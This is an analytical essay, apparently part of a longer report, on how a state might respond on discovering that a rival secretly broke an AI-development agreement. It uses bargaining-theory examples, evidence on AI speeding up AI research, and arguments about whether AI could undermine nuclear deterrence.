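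A state that discovers the cheating might not need leaks to catch up if it has more chips and researchers than the cheater. If it could double its capability every four months while the cheater still took six, it would catch up in two years.

### Whether leads widen by themselves

A lead can widen by itself only if AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

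According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

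The cheater's lead would depend heavily on which of these figures is right. If AI makes the cheater progress *s* times as fast as the finder for a year after discovery, a fourfold lead becomes a lead of 4ˢ. It would grow to only 4.6-fold if *s* is 1.1, but to 7-fold at 1.4, 14-fold at 1.9 and 56-fold at 2.9. The calculation treats progress on the index as if it were measured in doublings and assumes that the finder gets no such help from AI, so it illustrates how much the uncertainty matters but is a poor forecast of any real race.

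By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. If this is typical, *s* is close to 1 and the lead in the example stays about fourfold.

In an interview published in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier statement, because AI could help with many tasks without speeding up the whole process much.

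OpenAI's data show a much sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

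AI-assisted research is only one possible explanation for the jump. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare computing power available. If so, the jump came from a backlog and is little evidence of whether a lead would widen by itself. A finder might even benefit, because it could build up a similar backlog by continuing permitted research while the agreement lasted.

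Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that time to later training and reasoning models. Two broader capability indexes show no break matching the one in the loss data, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

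Even a real doubling of the pace would not prove that it will keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the feedback loop needed to sustain this compounding, in which better AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort and produces better AI.

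The METR findings convinced Davidson that better AI adds much more labour than expected. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Limited computing power has not yet prevented a twofold speed-up, which is evidence against the view that it is already a severe bottleneck, though it could become one later. Davidson now thinks a runaway acceleration is more likely than before, but still far from inevitable.

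The 2026 evidence therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, though nobody knows by how much. The case for a lead that widens by itself is weaker, because the leader would also have to benefit more from the speed-up than its followers do.

### How closely followers trail the leaders

Recent competition between American companies suggests that followers can catch up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger compared companies' progress on a capability index in November 2026. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced, and it pulled ahead. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

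On this account, each company sped up once, about a year apart. If the leader's advantage had compounded, OpenAI should have pulled further ahead during that year. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both speed-ups, and that Anthropic adopted it later. This would undercut METR's view that most of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI assistance. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise dates an acceleration in three of the four measures it studied to the arrival of reasoning models and related changes in training.

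A follower closing a gap of about a year gives some support to matching, since the cheater's lead in the example is also a year. But neither company had held back its research to comply with a treaty, whereas a finder might have fewer chips and less experienced staff after years of compliance. OpenAI was also selling its reasoning models to the public, which at least showed competitors that the approach worked, while the cheater would have hidden its methods.

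Companies already guard this kind of knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff considered most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could use what it knows, and that it can keep at least some of that knowledge from them.

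Stolen methods may also be less useful to a state that lacks computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses techniques that help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In one hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If a state that discovered the cheating had kept its own training runs below an agreed ceiling, it could copy such a technique but would gain little until it had enough chips for larger runs. If getting them took longer than a year or two, the cheater's lead could last through the race even if it never widened by itself.

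## Late discovery: the power already lost and the power still to be lost

If the cheater's lead would last through a race, the finder is too late to restore the balance by matching the cheater. In the bargaining theory, the finder has a reason to attack only if force could prevent it from losing more power, however much it has already lost.

### Why lost power is no reason to fight

Suppose the finder's chance of winning a war has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 and will stay there. To regain its old position, the finder would have to fight with the lower chance. With the figures used earlier (*d* = 0.9, and a war that reduces the finder's payoff by 0.2 a year), fighting is worth (0.3 − 0.2)/0.1 = 1. The cheater can match that by conceding a tenth of the stake every year. Because the cheater's power has stopped growing, it will not be able to demand better terms next year. For the same reason, Bas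 and Coe predict peace once both states have a new weapon.

The result changes if the finder still has power to lose. It attacks if *p*₁ − *d*·*p*₂ is greater than 0.12, the condition for war derived earlier. In each row below, the finder's power was 0.6 before the cheating began, and the rest of the fall will come within a year.

| Chance at discovery | Chance a year later | Completed shift | Remaining shift | *p*₁ − 0.9*p*₂ | Choice |
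|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | Fight |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Acquiesce |

Only the side that has lost the most power by the time it discovers the cheating keeps the peace. For that side, war is worth 1 and the best peace is worth 1.45. At 0.5, war is worth 3 and the best peace is worth 1.

Power already lost before discovery reduces the finder's incentive for war. In the two rows that end at 0.2, losing an extra 0.1 before discovery lowers the finder's chance of winning a war, which reduces the left side of the condition by 0.1.

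Both decisions to fight depend on the cheater being able to dictate terms next year. If the finder could instead keep everything that peace saves, and war would also make the cheater lose 0.2 a year, peace would be worth 4.6 to the finder in those two rows and it would not attack.

Lost power can still be a reason to strike, but only if the strike would recover some of it. Destroying a hidden data centre, for example, might raise the finder's chance from 0.3 to 0.4 and so improve the terms it could expect in future. The finder would have no such target if it had lost power because models were copied.

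### Two deadlines

The finder's deadline for matching the cheater is different from its deadline for attacking. It can no longer match the cheater once resuming the forbidden work would not close the gap. An attack comes too late when the finder would lose little more power by waiting, or when it has become too weak to gain from a war.

The second limit follows from the worst peace in the model, which gives the finder the whole stake this year and nothing afterwards, and so is worth 1. War is worth more than that only if the finder's chance of winning is above 1 − *d* + *c*, or 0.3 with these figures. At 0.3 or below, no future loss, however large, can make an attack worthwhile. If war cost 0.4 a year instead of 0.2, the limit would be 0.5, and none of the finders in the table would attack.

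This assumes the cheater will give up the entire stake for a year to avoid a war. If it offered only half, the limit would fall from 0.3 to 0.25. War therefore remains an option for the finder for longer if the cheater refuses to make concessions to gain time.

The deadline for matching the cheater and the deadline for attacking it can pass in either order. A finder at 0.5 may be unable to close the cheater's lead by racing, but still have good reason to attack if it expects to fall to 0.2. A finder at 0.3 is too weak to attack, but it could still catch up if the cheater's methods leaked. The supposed choice between fighting and acquiescing arises only when the deadline for matching has passed and the deadline for attacking has not. If the discovery comes late enough, both deadlines have passed, and neither racing nor war is a sensible option.

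Matching can also remove the motive for war without restoring the balance. Suppose the finder's chance of winning is 0.4 and will fall to 0.2 if it does nothing. If it instead resumes the forbidden work and both states then grow at the same rate, the cheater keeps its fourfold lead. If power depends on the ratio between the two states' capabilities, the finder's chance stays at 0.4. The left side of the condition is then 0.04, well below the threshold, because the finder has no further decline to prevent.

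The case for war therefore holds only if matching can neither undo the cheater's gain nor stop it from growing. The gain could keep growing despite matching if the cheater's lead widened by itself, or if the finder needed several years to build the chips and data centres for a race.

### A programme found half-grown

The table of three cases leaves out how a programme develops. A new programme may do little at first, then improve quickly, then level off. Here is one possible path for the finder's chance of winning if it does not interfere.

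| Years since the programme began | Chance that year | Chance the next year | *p*₁ − 0.9*p*₂ | Response if discovered that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.078 | Hold off |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.130 | Fight |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.185 | Fight |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Fight |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.052 | Acquiesce |

The motive for war is strongest in year 2, when the programme is half-grown and the finder's chance of winning is about to fall fastest. In year 0 nearly all the damage lies ahead, but the finder can put off the costs of war for a year at little risk and still has time to try matching the programme. By year 4 most of the damage has been done.

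A half-built nuclear bomb adds little to a state's strength, so a rival loses little by waiting until the programme seems about to succeed, as in Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). An AI programme, however, would probably produce useful models long before it reached its final goal, so a state that discovered it would grow weaker as it waited. That state would have to decide earlier, when it knew less about where the programme was heading.

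The finder's motive to fight lasts longer if the cheater's lead widens by itself. If the cheater's progress slowed in year 3 and the finder's chance fell only from 0.35 to 0.33, the left side would be 0.053 and the finder would hold off. If better AI kept speeding up the cheater's research, the chance might fall to 0.25, as in the table, and the finder would fight. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, likewise expects preventive attacks to become more likely if AI systems can improve themselves and quickly change the military balance. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states may feel they have time to catch up. But once the finder's chance is below 0.3, the motive cannot return, even if the lead keeps widening forever.

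The cheater therefore gains by hiding until it has finished. In the table, it is safe from a rational attack if it can stay hidden until year 4. Bas and Coe report that the Soviet Union delayed its first nuclear test, held in 1949, until it had enough material for more bombs, because a state with only one bomb would have been vulnerable to attack. A state with a forbidden model could likewise delay revealing it by keeping it out of its weapons and its economy, but it would have to forgo most of the model's benefits in the meantime.

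While a cheater is still vulnerable, it has every reason to make concessions, whatever it plans to do later, so the finder can learn little from its good behaviour. Bas and Coe, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, write that the Soviet Union was careful not to provoke the United States into war before it had nuclear weapons, but became much more aggressive after deploying them and approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

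### What discovery leaves uncertain

A defector or a satellite photograph may prove that a secret programme exists without showing how large it is, when it will mature or whether the cheater has other sites. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects outsiders to struggle to monitor progress towards AGI with any precision. He also argues that leaders' beliefs about that progress matter more for stability than its actual pace. The probabilities in the condition for war are such beliefs, and doubts about the programme's size, its timing and other sites each change them differently.

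The finder that believes it is at 0.5 and will fall to 0.2 has a best estimate of 0.32 for the left side, far above the threshold.

Doubt about the programme's size can weaken the case for war in two ways. If the programme is smaller than the finder believes, the finder's chance may fall only to 0.45. The left side is then 0.095, and the finder should not attack. If the programme is much larger, the finder's chance may already be 0.3, and war is then worth no more than the worst possible peace. Evidence that a small programme is harmless might look, from outside, much like the visible part of a large one.

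Timing matters because the finder can postpone a war. If it knew that its chance would stay at 0.5 for another year, the left side would be only 0.05 and the finder would wait. If the fall will come next year with probability *q*, the left side is 0.05 + 0.27*q*, and the finder attacks if *q* is above about 0.26. It may therefore start a war even if it thinks the programme will probably not mature within the year.

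A victory achieves little if the cheater can rebuild at a site the finder never found. The finder loses a total of 2 by going to war and gains a stake worth 10 if it wins a lasting victory. If a hidden site would undo a victory with probability *h*, war is worth 5(1 − *h*) − 2, which exceeds the value of the worst peace only if *h* is below 0.4. A finder that learned of the programme by luck, from a single defector, might find it hard to be confident that *h* is that low.

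These effects work against each other. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* similarly argues that uncertainty about AGI might create especially strong pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. In the example, uncertainty about timing favours an early attack, while uncertainty about hidden sites favours restraint.

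*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. An agreement would provide a threshold of sorts, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs. But crossing the ceiling shows only that the cheater has broken the agreement, not that an attack is worthwhile. In the table of the programme's growth, the breach happens in year 0, and an attack becomes worthwhile a year later. With a stricter ceiling, the delay could be much longer.

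Bas and Coe explain that a cheater's own account of its progress is worthless unless someone can check it, because a state that fears attack will claim slow progress whether or not this is true. Its response to a request for inspections is more informative. A cheater that has achieved little may gain by letting inspectors in, since this could remove the motive for an attack, whereas one close to success gains by delaying them. Refusing inspection is therefore some evidence of an advanced programme, but it is weak evidence, because a state might also refuse in order to protect unrelated military secrets.

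### The cheater's own reasons to strike

The cheater may attack first. One reason is to preempt the finder, which it may expect to strike at any moment once it learns of the discovery.

Suppose again that the finder is at 0.5 and heading for 0.2. If the finder holds off, the cheater gives up this year's stake and takes everything afterwards, which is worth 9. Suppose also that whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.6, and that war reduces the cheater's payoff by 0.2 a year. Striking first is then worth 4 to the cheater, and being struck first is worth 2. Because peace is worth so much more, the cheater should strike only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If the side that struck first would win with probability 0.7, the threshold would drop to 50 per cent.

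But the cheater can also work out the finder's incentives. If they favour attack, the cheater should be close to certain that the finder will attack. The cheater could try to remove the finder's motive by offering inspections or stopping the programme. If it did not think the finder would believe it, it might prefer to attack first, which would give the finder still more reason to hurry.

In a chapter for the same volume as Mueller's, Fearon doubts that a leader who believed AGI had made a disarming nuclear strike more likely to succeed would launch one in cold blood. He thinks it more likely that this kind of mutual fear would lead to disaster in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war. The discovery of a secret programme could start such a crisis even if neither government had planned for one.

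The cheater also has a preventive reason to use force, to keep its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which the race could lead to war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same pattern for preventive attacks in general.

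The bargaining theory gives two reasons to expect this pattern. A state with a monopoly fights from a strong position, while a state trying to prevent one may already be falling behind. The owner of a new technology has also seen what it can do, so it does not face the uncertainty that Bas and Coe say makes earlier wars rare.

Burdette and Demelash study a race, but their finding also applies to a broken agreement, because the cheater may be the state with the monopoly. Suppose the cheater would win a war now with probability 0.8, but the finder is starting to match it and this probability will fall to 0.5 within a year. The left side of the condition is then 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35. War now is worth 6 to the cheater, and the best peace is worth 3.7 if the finder can dictate terms later. Successful matching can therefore provoke the cheater to attack, and its motive grows with the success of the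 matching.

By Powell's test, there is still room for a deal, because the two sides could secure a combined 8.7 by fighting, less than the 10 available. The finder might, for instance, promise to stop short of full parity. The commitment problem would then be reversed, because the cheater would have to trust a promise from a state that was catching up and had been deceived before.

### Whether to announce the discovery

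At first the cheater may not know that it has been caught, and the state that caught it has to decide whom to tell. That state could publish its evidence, confront the cheater in private, inform a few allies, or say nothing while it prepares a response.

Publishing the evidence makes other governments more likely to join in sanctions or export controls. An accusation without evidence could look like an excuse to leave an agreement that the accuser no longer liked.

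The evidence may, however, reveal how the finder got it. Publishing the exact layout of a secret data centre could expose the person who supplied the plans and deprive the finder of its best way to learn whether there are other sites. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that this fear often deters states that would like to reveal intelligence about violations. They propose an international organisation equipped to analyse sensitive intelligence and act on it without making it public. An AI agreement could include such a body to receive the finder's evidence in confidence and then demand an inspection on its own authority. Both sides would have to trust it to keep secrets, including those of the state under suspicion.

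An announcement also changes what the cheater does next. Suppose the finder at 0.5 thinks the programme has a 20 per cent chance of maturing within a year. That is below the 26 per cent at which it would attack, so it waits and makes the discovery public. If the cheater then rushes to finish and the chance rises to 40 per cent, the finder has a reason to attack.

The cheater might instead copy its models to other places and scatter its chips. If this raised the chance of a hidden site surviving a war from 20 to 50 per cent, an attack would no longer be worthwhile, and the finder would have lost its military option by speaking up. A finder that seriously intends to attack therefore has a motive to stay silent, and its silence gives the cheater no chance to back down.

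Any other states that signed the agreement will react too. Some may feel threatened by the cheater's programme and start their own. Others may conclude that cheating is more common than they had thought and that they would face few consequences for it. American leaders weighed these dangers when they learned of secret nuclear programmes. They tended to hide what they knew when they thought a programme could no longer be stopped and expected other states to follow its example. Otherwise, they shared the information to organise pressure. A government that discovers cheating on AI limits only after the gains are irreversible would have much the same reasons to stay silent. But if governments suspect that violations are often covered up, they will have less confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

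A country that discovers the cheating and wants to match it has another reason to stay silent, because it could resume the forbidden work without alarming a stronger rival. But it would then be breaking the agreement too. If a third country found out about this work first, the country that stayed silent would have to prove that it had only been responding, using evidence it had chosen not to show anyone.

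A private confrontation avoids some of these problems. The cheater can stop without public humiliation, and the finder can still threaten to publish what it found. But the confrontation also warns the cheater, so the finder should first learn what it can about other sites.

### Revenge, reputation and past losses

The claim that past losses give no reason to fight assumes that leaders care only about what they can still gain or lose, but real governments may also act out of anger.

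Stein (2019) argues in *Vengeful Citizens, Violent States* that leaders with highly vengeful populations can use carefully chosen rhetoric to awaken the desire for revenge and turn it into support for war. Years of secret cheating would give such leaders plenty to cite. In the table of three cases, the finder at 0.3 prefers peace by only 0.45, less than half of one year's stake. If punishing the cheater were worth more than 0.45 to its leaders or voters, the finder would fight because of the completed shift.

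This is a good objection to the theory as a prediction, but it is less persuasive as advice because the state that discovered the cheating would probably lose that war. The government also has some control over public anger, since it can try to keep the breach secret.

A desire to be known for enforcing agreements is different because its benefits lie in the future. If the finder punishes this breach, other states may be less tempted to break their own agreements with it. A benefit worth more than 0.45 would again be enough to change the decision when the chance of winning is 0.3. But the benefit depends on the punishment succeeding, and a state that attacks with a 30 per cent chance of winning is more likely to show others that cheating works. The finder could probably do more for its reputation with a penalty it could carry through. The argument is stronger at 0.5, where the finder already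 has a reason to fight.

Leaders may also count past losses when they should not. *Hawkish Biases* lists several errors of judgement that make conflict more likely. One is a willingness to take risks to avoid a loss, which prolongs conflict by making the parties reluctant to settle.

War gives the finder at 0.3, for example, a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 8 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth −2, for an average of 1. Peace gives it 1.45 for certain. Before the cheating, when its chance was 0.6, it could have expected an average of 4 from fighting, and its leaders may still regard 4 as rightfully theirs. Compared with 4, peace is a certain loss, and only war might recover it. Leaders who think this way could choose war even though it is worse on average.

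*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* tested a related idea on high-ranking political and military leaders, who did an investment task with real money, framed as a story about war and peace. Fear of losing status made people more likely to keep putting money into a failing investment, although having power protected them from the worst effects. A great power that a rival has just deceived has suffered a blow to its status, but an experiment with small sums cannot show how its government would behave when the stakes include nuclear war.

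The finder also has a sound reason to look back, because past cheating is evidence of how much more power it may lose. A state that cheated for years may well have other sites and larger ambitions. Suppose the finder is at 0.35 and at first expects to fall only to 0.3, which puts the left side at 0.08. If the length of the deception convinces it that it will fall to 0.2, the left side rises to 0.17 and it attacks. The finder would still be responding to the remaining shift, as the theory says it should, but it would have estimated that shift from the cheater's past conduct.

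That inference can easily go too far. *Hawkish Biases* also describes a tendency to blame an adversary's hostile acts on its fixed character and overlook its circumstances, including the effect of one's own hostility. The cheater may have started its programme because it suspected the finder of running one. If so, inspections of both states might slow the programme more than the finder expects.

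## Whether AI could shift power far enough

The examples so far assumed that a secret AI programme would sharply reduce the finder's chance of winning a war, for instance from 0.6 to 0.3. This assumption may not hold if both states have a second-strike capability. An army with far better drones still cannot march on a capital if the defender would respond by destroying the attacker's cities. For cheating to shift power, AI must either weaken nuclear deterrence or help the cheater win something for which the finder would not risk nuclear war.

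### The case for a large shift

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many disputes while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all rivals.

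Subnuclear dominance might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A strategic monopoly would require something that defeats nuclear forces, such as sensors that expose submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops every missile fired in retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to also speed up all later military research, so its owner's advantage would not rest on any one weapon. They suggest its owner might overwhelm rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

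In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five "hard national security problems" posed by AGI, two of which are shifts of power between states. One state might suddenly acquire decisive "wonder weapons", or the global balance of power might change more broadly. (The other three are non-experts building weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that threaten security through their own agency, and strategic instability.) A broad shift could come from economic growth alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI agents could do the work of a skilled labour force, so a country's strength would depend on how capable its AI was and how many chips it had to run it.

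In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the capabilities that AGI's advocates have claimed for it. They include irresistible attack, near-perfect defence, explosive growth, and tools that could manipulate and "reprogram" an adversary's political system.

These routes would change different parts of the bargain. Better drones would improve the cheater's chance of winning battles. A disarming strike or a missile defence would reduce the damage it could suffer in a war. Economic growth would pay for more of both kinds of capability, though only after some years. Political manipulation might make war unnecessary if the cheater could paralyse the finder's government or turn its voters against resistance.

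### Why a nuclear state is hard to coerce

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that any of this would give a state much power over a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter in the same volume, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, he uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence and says his argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives.

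Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army, and less because of their destructive power. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 7 per cent of the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim government stop developing its own. The example is not a pure test of nuclear deterrence because, as Fearon notes, North Korea could also do great damage to Seoul with conventional missiles.

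Nuclear states can still fight each other, but the stronger side may not win. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still outbid its opponent by accepting more of that risk.

The outcome of such an auction depends on what each state stands to gain and lose. Suppose a state gains *V* if its opponent gives way and loses *L* in a nuclear war. It does better by holding out than by giving way as long as the risk of war is below *V*/(*V* + *L*). Suppose the finder and the cheater dispute an island worth 10 to the finder and 5 to the cheater, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The finder will accept a risk of up to 10/110, about 9 per cent, and the cheater up to 5/105, about 5 per cent. If the risk rises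 steadily, the cheater backs down first. Better drones change neither limit, so they help the cheater only if they can end the dispute before the risk becomes serious.

To escape this, the cheater would need either to destroy the finder's nuclear forces before they could fire or to stop nearly everything they fired.

An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. According to Fearon, thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand.

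*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how good the odds would have to be. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *R* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *a* the cost of mounting it. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than:

(*a* + (1 − π)*R*) / π

Suppose *a* is 1, *R* is 100, and the strike has a thousand steps that must all work and that fail independently.

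| Reliability of each step | Chance that every step works | Prize needed to justify the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 175 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 11.6 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 2 |

If each step fails once in a thousand times, the prize would have to be worth more than the country's losses from retaliation to justify a strike. If each step fails only once in ten thousand times, the strike begins to look attractive for a large enough prize. A leader would need to know which failure rate applied, and there is no good way to find out without a realistic test. The attacker could aim several missiles at each target to make up for failures, but an error in the software that located the targets could make them all miss. AI could run better simulations, but those would still rest on assumptions that only a real attack could check.

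The paper that supplies the formula argues instead that a race to AGI has no equivalent of the second strike, so the expected harm from a disaster does not deter a state from pressing ahead. Fearon's argument contradicts this premise, at least for nuclear states, because the loser of the race would still have its missiles.

The loser could also make its nuclear weapons harder to destroy. Fearon mentions decoys and weapons hidden in the oceans, in space or even inside the rival's territory. If AI made the oceans transparent, the nuclear powers could move submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. A cyberattack on the weapons' control systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could respond by disconnecting more systems from outside networks and using printed tables of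 random codes.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and cheap decoys multiply the objects a defence has to track. A state can also deliver a bomb without a missile. Fearon suggests that smugglers who bring in large quantities of drugs could bring in small nuclear devices, and points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields.

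Suppose the two economies start out equal, and AI lets the cheater's grow by 20 per cent a year while the finder's grows by 3 per cent. After ten years the cheater's economy would be 4.6 times as large. That is an enormous change, but North Korea already faces a far larger economic gap and nobody has invaded it. Fearon also expects growth to be slower than the technology would allow. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, and the people who build and use the weapon will disagree about thousands of smaller decisions.

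*Political manipulation.* If AGI could quickly persuade a huge majority of a country's people to believe whatever its owner wanted, Fearon concedes that little could be done. He finds this scenario fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. Division could still help the cheater, because a government would struggle to organise a response if its citizens doubted the evidence of a breach.

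Fearon concludes that neither wonder weapons nor a systemic shift in power is likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or a preemptive attack. On his view, the shift in power that has already happened and the shift still to come would both matter little to the finder's survival, however large the cheater's lead in AI becomes. The finder would then have little reason to fight, and acquiescing would harm it much less than is assumed in the case for a forced choice.

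### Where the argument is weakest

One objection is that nobody can say what a superintelligence could not do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of argument and calls it "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules. He argues that if any power consistent with physics is allowed, policy discussion is impossible and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere.

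He does describe some limits that should apply to any machine. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, a computer can't predict the route before the order goes out. Outcomes that depend on vast numbers of hidden interactions are also unpredictable, because nobody can get the necessary information. These limits protect some parts of a nuclear force better than others. A submarine captain can choose a course at random, but a better sensor might still detect traces the submarine leaves in the ocean.

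A more practical weakness is that Fearon says little about how long his countermeasures would take, though a state could carry out most of them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated science, a state on that schedule might never catch up with new ways to defeat its forces. The paper argues that preparing a wide variety of ways to attack is safer than trying to repair the present systems.

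The delay affects the cheater too. To expose the finder's submarines, it would have to build sensors and place them across the oceans, and the finder might notice this work. Some countermeasures also take much less time than building a new warhead. A government can order bombers to disperse in a day, and could disconnect some control systems within months. The danger is greatest where the cheater's attack needs only software and the finder's response needs new hardware.

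Cyberwar fits that description best, and Fearon makes an exception for it. If only one side could remove every intruder from its systems while disabling the other side's military communications, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he expects that this would slightly favor peace, because neither could be sure its weapons would work when needed. Secret cheating makes a one-sided advantage more likely, since the other side would not know it had to prepare.

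A state could reduce this risk while an agreement was still in force. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put resilience ahead of winning the race and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Much of this work would not require forbidden training runs. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) likewise recommends military uses of AI that exploit deception and cyber resilience, along with large numbers of weapons and delegated command. Fearon expects a weaker nuclear state to rely on decoys and secure networks too.

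Fearon's argument also deals mainly with complete escape from retaliation, but partial protection could matter in a nuclear auction. In the dispute over the island, suppose a missile defence cuts the cheater's expected loss from 100 to 40. That would still be a catastrophe, but the cheater would accept a risk of up to 5/45, or about 11 per cent. The finder's limit is 9 per cent, so the finder would have to back down first.

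He accepts that AI might reduce the expected damage from retaliation in this way. His doubts about a deliberate first strike do not affect the example, which only requires the cheating state to become more willing to let a crisis continue. But its leaders would have to trust an untested defence, and the state that discovered the cheating could restore the old balance by adding enough weapons to raise the expected damage again.

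### Taiwan and other stakes short of survival

Even an intact deterrent does not protect everything a state values. Fearon concedes that better battlefield technology can still decide who holds marginal territory, where neither side's survival is at stake. His examples include Azerbaijan, which used drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, though neither side in that war had nuclear weapons.

Taiwan is the most important case for a US-China agreement. Fearon writes that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and he recommends protecting them as nuclear forces are protected, with mobile launchers, submarines and aircraft that are hard to find. On balance he expects AI to favour the defence, because an invader has to cross open ground or water under accurate fire. He adds that speed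 would matter, since a defender needs time to adjust.

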